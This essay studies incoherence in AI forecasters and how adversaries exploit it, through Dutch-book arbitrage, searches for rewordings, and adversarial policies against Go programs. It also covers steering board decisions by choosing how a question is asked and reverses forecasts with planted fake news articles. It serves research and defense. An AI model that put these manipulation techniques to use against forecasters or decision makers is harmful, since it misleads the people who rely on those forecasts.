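Potash is interested in this because of Scientist AI, a system proposed by the safety organization LawZero. It would answer some questions directly and others by averaging over possible explanations, and the two methods should agree.

One test item concerns a fictional textile plant that may close. Several newspapers have reported on it, and each is either careful or careless. The prompt gives their track records but doesn't state which kind each one is. The records imply a 0.258 chance that one paper, the *Gazette*, is careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

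Suppose a forecaster gets all these parts right but answers 0.40 when someone asks directly whether the plant will close. A bettor sells it a ticket that pays $1 on closure for $0.40, then buys back the same payout through two called-off bets, one that stands only if the *Gazette* is careful and one that stands only if it is careless. The bet that stands costs $0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and $0.374 if it is careless. To cover the $0.26 difference, the bettor also pays $0.193 for a ticket that pays $0.26 if the *Gazette* is careless. The net cost is then $0.307 in both cases, and the bettor keeps about $0.09 whether or not the plant closes.

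Potash put such questions to seven models, each in a separate call. Besides the newspapers, the questions involved maintenance logs that pointed to one of three faults, tables of counts from a battery factory, and claims with several parts, each reported by sources of varying reliability. Some items stated every probability, while others used only words such as "usually".

Potash uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to measure the gap between the direct answer and the answer built from the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

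### Noise and persistent inconsistency

A gap on one question could result from its wording, so Potash asked some of the items in three ways: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest an unstable model whose errors cancel out, while three gaps of +0.3 would suggest a real disagreement between the direct answer and its parts.

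The calculation has two steps. The noise is the typical spread among the three gaps for the same item:

noise² = average over items of the variance among the three gaps.

The persistent part comes from the mean of the three gaps. Three noisy gaps rarely cancel exactly, so even a model with no real disagreement would have some nonzero means. Averaging three gaps divides the variance of the noise by three, and Potash subtracts what is left:

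persistent² = average over items of (mean gap)² − noise²/3.

| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Average gap, log-odds | Persistent part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
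| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap in log-odds and almost the same noise, but very different persistent parts. As the wording changes, GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, while Gemini's scatter around other values, so asking again wouldn't remove Gemini's gaps. The persistent part is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

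Potash considers the persistent kind more serious for a system that combines many answers, because averaging over wordings can't remove it. That's right for an honest user, but a bettor can trade on either kind. Potash's "noise" may be either a steady effect of the wording or pure chance.

Potash gave each model each wording only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. Li and colleagues measured random variation in Jev by sending identical requests twice. A bettor would want to both vary the wording and repeat identical requests.

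### Exact on most items, wrong on a few

DeepSeek's persistent part is larger than its average gap because the persistent part squares the errors, which gives large errors much more weight than they have in the average gap. The two figures also come from somewhat different sets of items. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most items, with a median gap of only 0.013, but consistently off on a few.

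If a model were exact on 95% of items and off by the same amount on each of the other 5%, a persistent part of 0.27 would imply an error of 1.2 log-odds on those 5%. An error of that size occurs when the model answers 77% directly but its answers about the parts of the question imply 50%. An auditor who checked a typical item would find no error.

Simple checks wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The probabilities each model gave to the possible causes nearly always added up to about 1. The models also did almost perfectly on the battery tables, where they had to predict what would happen if a technician charged a random battery slowly. This is difficult because technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from one production line, so the slowly charged batteries aren't a fair sample.

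DeepSeek and GLM each failed once on these tables, both on the same item. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the slowly charged batteries. In its other answers it got every part of the correct calculation right, and those parts give 0.605. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 when the parts in its own answers give 0.275.

The larger gaps were mostly on claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, where the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On maintenance logs, which were also purely verbal, the averages were 0.08 and 0.11, so vague words alone don't explain the failures. DeepSeek's persistent part, by contrast, was larger on items that stated every number. This is especially convenient for a bettor, who can calculate the right answer to those items.

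The models erred in different directions. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers about the parts implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. But most of the persistent inconsistency varied from item to item, so a developer can't correct it by adding a constant and a bettor can't fully exploit it with one rule.

More reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 400 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When a different wording of the same question led a model to reason for longer, the gap didn't change in size.

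### Where an adversary should look

The most promising targets seem to be questions the model is unsure about, asked in formats that it doesn't treat as equivalent. Dragonevskiy planned to measure the incoherence of four small open models by a single median, which was practically zero for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But when Dragonevskiy traded that model's answers to Russian yes-or-no questions against its answers to English true-or-false questions, the profit per unit of stake averaged 0.064 and was above 0.25 on 13% of the statements.

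These profits were also concentrated in a few subjects. In books made from negations and rewordings, the median profit was zero for questions about capital cities and 0.43 to 0.48, out of a possible 0.5, for questions comparing the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy found this pattern only after the planned test had come out near zero, so it is promising but unconfirmed.

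Potash's gap can also help a bettor find bets that are profitable only on average. Within every model, answers with a larger gap tended to be further from the truth, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to it. When Gemini's gap was above 0.5 log-odds, the answer built from its parts was closer than its direct answer 64% of the time, so a bettor should usually trade against the direct answer. For Haiku, the answer built from parts was closer only 28% of the time. These percentages come from 25 and 32 cases, so a bettor would want many more cases before staking much on them.

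Arbitrage may also be more profitable on questions about distant dates. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean arbitrage profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the next-day figure. Those prompts were also longer and more complicated, so the date may not be the cause. The bettor would also have to wait years to collect.

Results from one subject may not carry over to another. Andrews and Sarkar studied only stock returns, and they tried the different prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent. The subject clearly mattered for Jev. Li and colleagues found an average negation error four times the 0.016 reported in an audit they cite, in which Jev sorted texts by topic.

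Potash's estimates of persistent inconsistency are based on only 57 items. The plausible range for DeepSeek is 0.10 to 0.40, so DeepSeek clearly has a problem, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

All the profits are hypothetical, and modest trading costs would eliminate many of them. If GPT-OSS-120B bought at one cent below its stated probability and sold at one cent above, a bettor would have no guaranteed profit on roughly 94 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents to offset the bettor's average guaranteed profit.

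The books built on hidden causes also work only if somebody can find out which cause was present. A mechanic can open a pump to see which part is broken, but perhaps nobody can establish whether a newspaper is careful.

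## Experiments with an adversary that searches

In the audits and experiments so far, researchers chose their questions without reacting to the forecaster's answers. An adversary can use each answer to decide what to ask next, which may make rare errors much easier to find.

### Search and sampling

Suppose 1 in 10,000 sets of linked questions is exploitable. A bettor who tries sets at random will need about 10,000 tries on average to find one, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. In general, if a share f of the sets is exploitable, random sampling takes about 1/f tries on average.

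The bettor needs far fewer tries if versions of a question that fall short still reveal which changes help. Suppose there are ten choices to make about how to ask the question, such as the language, the answer format and which irrelevant note to include, and each choice has four options. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 versions. If only one of them moves the answer far enough from the plain wording's answer to be worth trading, random sampling takes about a million tries. But if each option shifts the answer by a fixed amount regardless of the other choices, the bettor can start with any version, try the other three options for the first choice, keep whichever of the four moves the answer furthest, and repeat for the other choices. This search takes 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 tries.

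This works only if each right choice widens the gap a little. If the gap appears only when all ten choices are right, the bettor learns nothing along the way and again needs a million tries. How much search helps therefore depends on the forecaster and has to be measured.

A search also picks up random noise. Suppose 1,000 pairs of questions have no real inconsistency, but the gap in each pair varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of the 1,000 gaps will typically be about 6.5 points. A bettor who can trade on those same answers keeps the profit, but one who comes back later will usually find that the gap has disappeared. To tell whether a search found stable errors, a researcher has to ask the questions with the largest gaps again.

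An auditor can try to predict the worst case from a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the most extreme results from a small set of queries to estimate the highest chance that any one query in a much larger set makes a model behave in some unwanted way. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. An auditor could apply the same method to arbitrage profits, although a factor of ten is the difference between a profit of 0.02 and one of 0.2. Both sets of queries came from the same pool, so the method predicts what more sampling from that pool would find. It doesn't cover a bettor who writes new questions in response to the forecaster's answers.

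### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have let an adversary freely choose questions for a leading AI forecaster and adapt them to its answers. Andrews and Sarkar, Filbry and colleagues, and Paleka and colleagues all fixed their questions in advance.

Two 2026 papers, *The Corroboration Illusion* and *One Fabrication Is Enough*, study deliberate attacks on forecasting systems, but in both the attacker plants news articles for the system to read and does not manipulate the questions. *The Corroboration Illusion* notes that a September 2026 survey of AI forecasting agents has no section on adversarial robustness.

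The evidence on search therefore comes from chess and Go programs, a legal classifier and some small language models.

### Turning the board around

Fluri and colleagues made the most direct comparison between search and sampling, using Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around doesn't change who is winning, so Leela should give both versions the same rating.

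The random test generated such positions and compared the ratings. The directed test used a genetic algorithm, which started with 1,000 random positions and scored each by how much rotating the board 180 degrees changed Leela's rating. The algorithm favored the positions with the largest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and randomly altered each result slightly. It repeated this for up to 20 generations, then started again with new positions. Each test covered 50,000 positions, and Fluri and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm three times. The table gives the share of positions on which the two ratings differed by more than each amount.

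| Difference above | Random | Genetic, run 1 | Genetic, run 2 | Genetic, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | below 0.01% | 0% |

The search found fewer small errors than random sampling and many more large ones. Counting every difference above 0.05 would make the search look like a failure.

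Fluri and colleagues report that search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling (0.09% against 0.01%). That ratio is very uncertain, because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five positions. The counts above 0.5 are more reliable, at about 25 positions for random sampling and 100 to 250 for search. Some of the positions found by search may be near copies of one another, since the algorithm makes new positions from old ones. However, the algorithm looked only at 180-degree turns, while the main random test in the paper took the largest difference over several rotations and reflections. If the random test in the table did the same, the comparison understates the advantage of search.

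Random sampling needed about 10,000 positions to find each difference above 0.75, while the search needed 500 to 1,250. This reduction is useful but far smaller than the one in the ideal case, from a million tries to 31. Leela's ratings of near misses were evidently only a weak guide to where the errors were.

An adversary's search matters more as the system it targets improves. Fluri and colleagues checked whether Leela's rating of a position stayed the same after it played its own recommended move. When they let it examine eight times as many positions before each rating, failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, and so harder to find with a random audit. They expect that in stronger systems such errors may become so rare that only a guided search can find them.

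Fluri and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text. A classifier used the facts of 500 court cases to predict whether each involved a violation of human rights. When they reworded one fact at random, the prediction rarely flipped, and only when it had been close to 50%. They then reworded the fact that received the most attention according to the classifier's internal weights. This reversed half of the predictions of "no violation", but only 7% of the predictions of "violation".

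A bettor could use this lopsidedness to predict which way a rewording will move the price. Customers of a commercial forecaster can't see its weights, but they could find the most influential fact by rewording each one in turn.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known case of an adversary that learns from its victim's answers comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

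The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it loses to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole group. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned this strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

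KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning, which makes it a forecaster. In the games it lost this way, it typically put that chance above 99% for most of the game, so a ticket paying $1 if its opponent won would have cost less than a cent at its odds. The estimate often stayed that high until one move before the capture.

The analogy is loose. The Go adversary made the unlikely event happen, while the bettor in our setting controls only the questions. KataGo's estimates were also wrong rather than incoherent. But KataGo is still an example of a forecaster that is excellent on typical positions and terrible on positions an opponent has searched for.

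KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version of KataGo. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version with KataGo set to search far more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others more thoroughly. A retrained adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92% against the program trained on hand-made positions, using 8% as much computing power as the defense. They also alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, but a new variant of the ring attack still won 90% of games against the resulting program. When they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, the new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

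The defenses did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round defense, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but it was always difficult to defend against an opponent who could search again after seeing the defense. A developer who fixes a published list of bad questions should expect the same difficulty.

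### What a median can hide

Dragonevskiy has the closest evidence for language models. The first experiment used 600 groups of linked claims, some about invented things and others about subjects such as capital cities, mountains and rivers. The groups tested negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons, with "if-then" claims added as an exploratory test. Four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters judged the claims in several formats, and Dragonevskiy read each probability from the likelihood of the answer's first word.

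Before running the experiment, Dragonevskiy decided to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. Only afterward did Dragonevskiy trade the Russian answers against the English ones, as described earlier. All four models could be exploited in this way:

| Model | Planned median profit | Average cross-wording profit | Statements with profit above 0.25 |
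|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

These profits are per unit of total stake, and each book contains two tickets, so a profit above 0.25 means the two answers to the same question differed by more than 50 percentage points.

For the largest model, a bettor who picked statements at random would find a gap like that in about eight tries. A bettor who picked only from the troublesome subjects could do better, since the median profit from negations and paraphrases about mountain heights was 0.43.

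Dragonevskiy says the model is unsure about the troublesome subjects, but for every type of claim, at least 90% of its answers were below about 6% or above about 94%. A profit of 0.43 on a claim and its negation means that the two probabilities sum to either 1.86 or 0.14. If the claim is that one mountain is higher than another, the model gives probabilities near 1 to both the claim and its negation, or near 0 to both.

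An answer near 50% from the commercial model Jev was a good sign that the negation would be mispriced. This Qwen model's first answer is little help in finding mispriced negations, so a bettor has to ask the question in a second way or learn which subjects to target.

The extreme answers also help explain the low medians, since a forecaster can be certain and coherent without knowing much. Dragonevskiy accepts that some of the larger Qwen models' apparent coherence comes from such answers.

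The cross-wording result came after the planned test, and it has other weaknesses. The two formats differ in both language and style, so it isn't clear which difference affects the answers. The models are also tiny by late-2026 standards. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 7-billion one, so these results don't support a simple prediction about larger models.

### A trader that learns where to bet

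In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced fixed rules for choosing bets with a small neural network that had to learn which bets were profitable. In each round, the network divided one unit of money among eight books against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four of the books were genuine, such as a claim and its negation, and the other four were decoys, such as a claim and the negation of an unrelated claim.

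The trader received the prices and some surface features of each pair, such as whether a sentence contained a negation, how many words the two sentences shared and whether their formats matched. Its input did not identify the decoys. Its reward was the guaranteed profit, which is always zero for a decoy.

The trader started with about half its money on genuine books, as it would by chance, and ended with about 75% (70% to 79% over four training runs). Dragonevskiy was training the language model at the same time to leave less profit, so the trader was learning against a model that kept changing.

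The experiment shows that an adversary can learn from profits alone which questions are worth pairing. But the task was fairly easy. A claim and its own negation share most of their words, while a claim and the negation of an unrelated one usually share few, so counting shared words may be enough to find many of the pairs worth making. The trader also couldn't write its own questions and only chose from eight books that somebody else had written.

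The 25% of the money placed on decoys would cost a real bettor more than the experiment suggests. Suppose a decoy's two claims have prices of $0.90 and $0.50. A bettor who thinks they are opposites sells a ticket on each for $1.40 in total. If both claims are true, the bettor pays out $2 and loses $0.60, or 0.30 per unit of stake. With that share of the money on such decoys, the worst-case loss is 0.075 per unit of total stake. If the genuine books earn 0.10 per unit, the other three quarters of the money also earns 0.075, which leaves no guaranteed profit.

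### Questions that only look equivalent

A person can make the same mistake as the trader. The forecasting test by Fluri and colleagues includes a question about whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and a supposed paraphrase about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a forecaster could reasonably give the second question a higher probability.

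Suppose the answers are 0.20 for deaths and 0.28 for casualties. A bettor who treats the questions as equivalent buys the deaths ticket, sells the casualties ticket and expects to keep the $0.08 difference. If fighting then kills 30 people and wounds 200, the bettor may have to pay out $1 and lose $0.92. If the casualties ticket were cheaper, the bettor could safely buy it and sell the deaths ticket, because 100 deaths are also 100 casualties. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but warn that they may have missed some that describe different events.

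Search makes this problem much worse, because it selects large gaps and false pairs tend to have them. For example, an adversary might search 10,000 pairs of supposedly equivalent questions, 1% of which aren't equivalent. Half of these false pairs might have a gap above 20 points, because the forecaster correctly notices the difference, compared with only 0.1% of the genuine pairs. A search for gaps above 20 points would then find about 50 false pairs and 10 genuine ones. The same 50 pairs would barely affect an audit of the average gap. False pairs make up a larger share of the finds when the forecaster is better, because a better forecaster makes fewer errors on genuine pairs and notices more of the differences in false ones.

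An attack on a fact-checking model can be counted as a success even when the rewritten claim no longer means the same thing. In an example from *AtomEval* (2026), the original claim is that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. Two rewrites change the fact-checker's verdict, but one also changes the year, which makes it a different claim. The usual success rate counts both as successes. *AtomEval* finds that this can substantially exaggerate how well such attacks work, and that a common automatic measure of similarity can miss a change as small as a year.

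Checking the pairs with a language model gives limited protection. *SPARTA* (2025) describes a search for rewordings that confuse systems that find objects in pictures, in which a language model scores whether each rewording keeps the original meaning. The researchers checked 310 pairs themselves and found that most of the model's mistakes were among the pairs it had given its top score. Its main weakness was accepting rewordings that weren't true paraphrases. An adversary who only needs to get past the checker will tend to find these wrongly accepted rewordings.

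Human checking is slow and doesn't remove all doubt. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) used human-validated matches to compare contracts on different prediction markets, but argues that traders still can't prove that such contracts are equivalent.

A bettor can profit on average even if some pairs might be false. Suppose a pair has a 10% chance of being false, and a false pair has a 20% chance of resolving in the way that costs the bettor $1. The average cost is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1, or 2 cents, so trading on a gap of 8 cents is still profitable on average. But the trade is no longer a Dutch book because it can lose money, and the bettor needs enough money to survive the losses.

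Books can also be false because a program misreads the forecaster's answers. Dragonevskiy found three such faults by comparing prices across formats. In one, a letter that stood for an answer option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole run. The apparent profits from these faults are not evidence of what the model believes, but a bettor could make them for real if the operator's own software made the same mistake and traded at the resulting price.

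The safest searches use relations that hold by construction. In chess, for example, a position without pawns keeps its value when the board is turned. With a forecaster, a bettor can repeat a question word for word and change only an irrelevant note, so that both tickets depend on the same event. Questions about different thresholds on a single published number are also safe, provided that the same rules settle all of them. A search restricted to such relations can't produce a false pair, but it also can't use translations, which Dragonevskiy's cross-wording books depended on.

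## Steering a decision without placing a bet

Suppose a company will launch a product if the risk of a recall is below 30%. A manager who wants the launch asks an AI forecaster for the probability of a recall and gets 27%. When the manager asks about the same risk in parts, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a supplier changes a component, a 60% chance of a recall if that happens, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. These answers imply a risk of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%.

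The manager shows the board the first answer, and the launch goes ahead. A manager who opposed the launch could have stopped it by showing the board the other three, and would also have been quoting the forecaster accurately.

An asker's range runs from the lowest to the highest answer they can get by asking in ways the decision maker would accept as the same question. Here it runs from 27% to 36%, or 9 percentage points. Whenever the decision threshold falls inside the range, the asker can control the decision by choosing how to ask. If the board's limit were 40%, it would approve the launch whichever of these ways the asker chose.

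A bettor could make only $0.09 per $1 ticket from this gap, before trading costs, but the manager's gain doesn't depend on the gap's size. If the launch brings the manager a $1 million bonus, being able to choose the answer is worth up to that much, even if the two answers are 29.9% and 30.1%.

### How often the choice matters

The best models Potash tested gave direct answers that differed from their answers built from parts by less than 2 points on average. If 100 plans had risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a 2-point range would let the asker control the decision on about two of them. The share is higher if most plans are close calls, and each extra way of reaching an answer can widen the range but not narrow it.

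Someone can also steer a decision by asking the same question repeatedly and reporting only a favorable answer. Suppose a forecaster's answers vary randomly around 33%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single answer has only about a 7% chance of being below 30%, but someone who asks 20 times has about a 75% chance of getting at least one such answer.

Comparing several options is sometimes safer than testing one against a threshold. Reason and colleagues point out that an inconsistency barely affects a choice if it is about the same size for every option. If splitting the question into parts adds 9 points to the risk of every possible launch date, the safest date stays the same. But an asker can make a preferred date look safer than the others by asking about it directly and about the others in parts.

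Reason and colleagues also studied using models to choose which data to collect next. Selection rules that would always lead to the same choice with a coherent model led to different choices with every approximate model they tried. The harm from these differences depended mainly on the models' accuracy, so a steered decision isn't necessarily a bad one. Neither 27% nor 36% is guaranteed to be closer to the truth.

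### What "if" means

An asker may have a choice of conditional questions even when the forecaster is perfectly coherent. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes between expected sales given an observed price and expected sales if somebody sets that price. An ice cream shop that charges more on hot days will sell more on days when its prices are high, but raising the price on an ordinary day would still reduce sales.

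The same thing can happen with a decision. Suppose a board may fire its chief executive, and there is a 20% chance that the executive has hidden a fraud. The chance that the share price falls is:

| | Board fires the executive | Board keeps the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 90% |
| No fraud | 30% | 40% |

Firing the executive lowers the risk by 10 points whether or not there is fraud. But suppose the board is certain to discover any fraud and fire the executive, and has only a 10% chance of firing the executive if there is no fraud. About 71% of firings would then follow a fraud, so the chance of a fall given a firing is 66%. The chance given no firing is 40%, because the board keeps the executive only if there is no fraud.

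An ally of the executive can ask what will happen if the board fires the executive and what will happen if it doesn't, then quote the answers, 66% and 40%. A rival can ask what firing and not firing would each cause, regardless of what the board had found, and quote 40% and 50%. All four answers are correct and fit a single probability distribution, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong.

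Potash's models nearly always handled this distinction when a table supplied the relevant counts, but a forecaster asked about a real board has no such table and has to guess what the board might know.

### Markets that choose policies

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy when applied to government. People bet on the result of each possible policy, the decision maker adopts the one with the best forecast, and the market refunds all bets on the other policies.

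In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that such prices measure what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. In one example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41%). The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads.

Coin A is the better choice today. But if traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, they will choose B only if it always lands heads. A ticket on B will therefore either pay $1 or be refunded, so it is worth buying at almost any price below $1. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this as a real market, B's price rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. A language model would also be right to give a very high probability if asked whether B will land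 heads if the market picks it.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are biased. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set prices, new information then arrives, and somebody decides after that. In the Manifold market, the price reflected the truth about B by the time the market closed. Dynomight replied with a version in which the market is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out. By my calculation, a fair price for B would then be about 74 cents, so a market that closed early would pick the worse coin. Hanson's answer is to hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

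He also recommends announcing when the decision will happen and letting people with inside information trade. For an AI forecaster, this would mean telling it everything the decision maker knows, which a board with a confidential investigation may not want to do.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson writes that the bias rarely reverses the advice, and suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a market would have approved. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to count only when the decision was random, and I think they would. If a market approves 500 of 1,000 proposals and the organizers reject 25 of those at random, 525 proposals are rejected in total, only 25 of them by chance. A forecast of what happens after a rejection would still mostly reflect the reasons the other 500 were rejected.

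*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues, more pessimistically, that randomizing gives causal estimates only by breaking the link between prices and decisions, which defeats the purpose of using prices to make decisions.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

If the company rejects every plan with a recall forecast of 30% or more, it never finds out whether the 36% forecast was right, so someone who uses that number to block a launch can't be proved wrong. The manager who quoted 27% is also hard to catch, because a recall should follow about a quarter of such forecasts anyway.

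A decision market that cancels bets on the options not chosen can reward experts for lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A. The expert is then rewarded for correcting the forecast for A and loses nothing on the false forecast for B, because bets on B are cancelled.

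Under the logarithmic rule, that reward averages only about 2 cents per dollar of subsidy. For that amount, the manager gets a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80% chance.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can make every expert in such a market honest if the decision maker always picks the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues show that a scoring rule can give experts an incentive to be honest exactly when every option has some chance of being chosen. One method is to divide each reward by the chance that the chosen option had of being picked. If the manager hires the lower-rated developer 5% of the time, rewards for forecasts about that developer are multiplied by 20 when this happens. The expert then expects the same reward for correcting A's price whichever developer the manager is likely to hire, and so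 has no reason to steer the decision.

This means the manager sometimes hires the worse developer, which in this example lowers the average chance of finishing on time by half a percentage point. Cutting the 5% to 1% would make that reduction smaller but multiply the rewards by 100 instead of 20, sharply raising the most the manager might have to pay. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid random choices, but it assumes that the decision maker has independent information of the same kind as the experts'.

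These remedies also assume that the experts care only about their scores. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out experts who prefer one decision for other reasons. A manager whose $1 million bonus depends on the decision would give up 2 cents to influence it.

### Planted news and moved prices

Someone who can't choose the question may still be able to change what the forecaster reads. In tests on prediction-market questions, *One Fabrication Is Enough* found that a single invented news article reversed 74% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. The effect was strongest in politics, at 88%, and weakest in sports, at 51%. The invented article moved 52% of all forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 17% for a genuine article.

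The researchers also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search for news themselves. These systems usually found the invented article and reversed between 22% and 74% of the opposing market forecasts, depending on the system and topic.

*The Corroboration Illusion* found that, in forecasters built on small open models, five invented articles raised the probability of "yes" by 13 to 22 points more than neutral articles did. That shift is larger than the 9-point range in the product launch. Whether the articles were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website made no difference.

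Average accuracy can hide this kind of manipulation. On the stock questions in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, forecasts predicted the right direction 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the invented article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. Consistency checks may not catch the manipulation either, because a false story can raise the probability of an event and lower that of its negation by the same amount.

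Filtering out suspicious passages cut reversals on stock questions from 74% to 23% but also removed about a third of the genuine news. In both papers, attackers could get around the defenses tested.

Moving market prices might also steer an AI forecaster's answer. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly moved prices in 817 markets and could still see the effects 60 days later. No published study appears to have moved a price and measured how much an AI forecaster's answer changed in response.

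*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives some reason to expect an effect. It reports that most models given market data make forecasts close to the market's, and that GPT-5 and Grok 4 follow the market more closely than Llama 4 Scout does. This is only a correlation, and the models and traders may be responding to the same news.

The effect is easier to calculate for someone who averages a model's forecast with the price. On a benchmark of liquid markets, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the best mixture gave about a third of the weight to its own system and the rest to the price. With those weights, a 15-point change in the price would move the combined forecast by about 10 points. But Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets with more traders and more trading were harder to manipulate. On ForecastBench, the price added nothing useful to the system's forecasts, so a developer could leave it out.

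### Fixing the question in advance

A decision maker can remove much of the range of answers an asker can choose from by settling the exact question before anyone sees an answer. The company's board could specify the wording, the model and the number of attempts, and have someone with no stake in the launch ask the question, so that the manager could no longer pick between 27% and 36%.

But someone has to write the question, and a manager who has privately tried several versions can recommend the one whose forecast suits them best. The board could draw the wording at random from a list of acceptable versions. A fixed question may also turn out to be bad. If engineers discover a new fault after the board has settled the wording, the board must either ignore the fault or allow a new wording, which gives the asker another chance to choose a favorable version.

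The board could also require the question to be asked in several forms. Suppose it asks for the chance of no recall and gets 68%, which implies a risk of 32%. The three routes now give risks of 27%, 32% and 36%, and the median is too high for a launch. A stricter rule would require every risk estimate to be below 30%. That protects the board from a manager who wants the launch, but an opponent can block a good plan by adding more forms until one gives an estimate above the limit.

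The stricter rule will also block good plans by accident. If the true risk is 28% and each answer has an independent random error of about 2 points, a single answer will be below 30% about 84% of the time, but five answers will all be below 30% only 42% of the time.

Asking in parts also takes more work. Potash needed seven calls for each question with three possible causes. And the extra answers won't necessarily correct an error they share, such as one caused by a planted article. Jhang found that asking models for several estimates doesn't always remove their biases.

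For conditional questions, the board first has to decide what it wants to know. The 66% and 40% chances of a fall after a firing are correct answers to different questions, so averaging them would be a mistake. If the board wants to know what effect firing the executive would have, it has to ask about that effect. Committing in advance to the other question would guarantee the wrong number.

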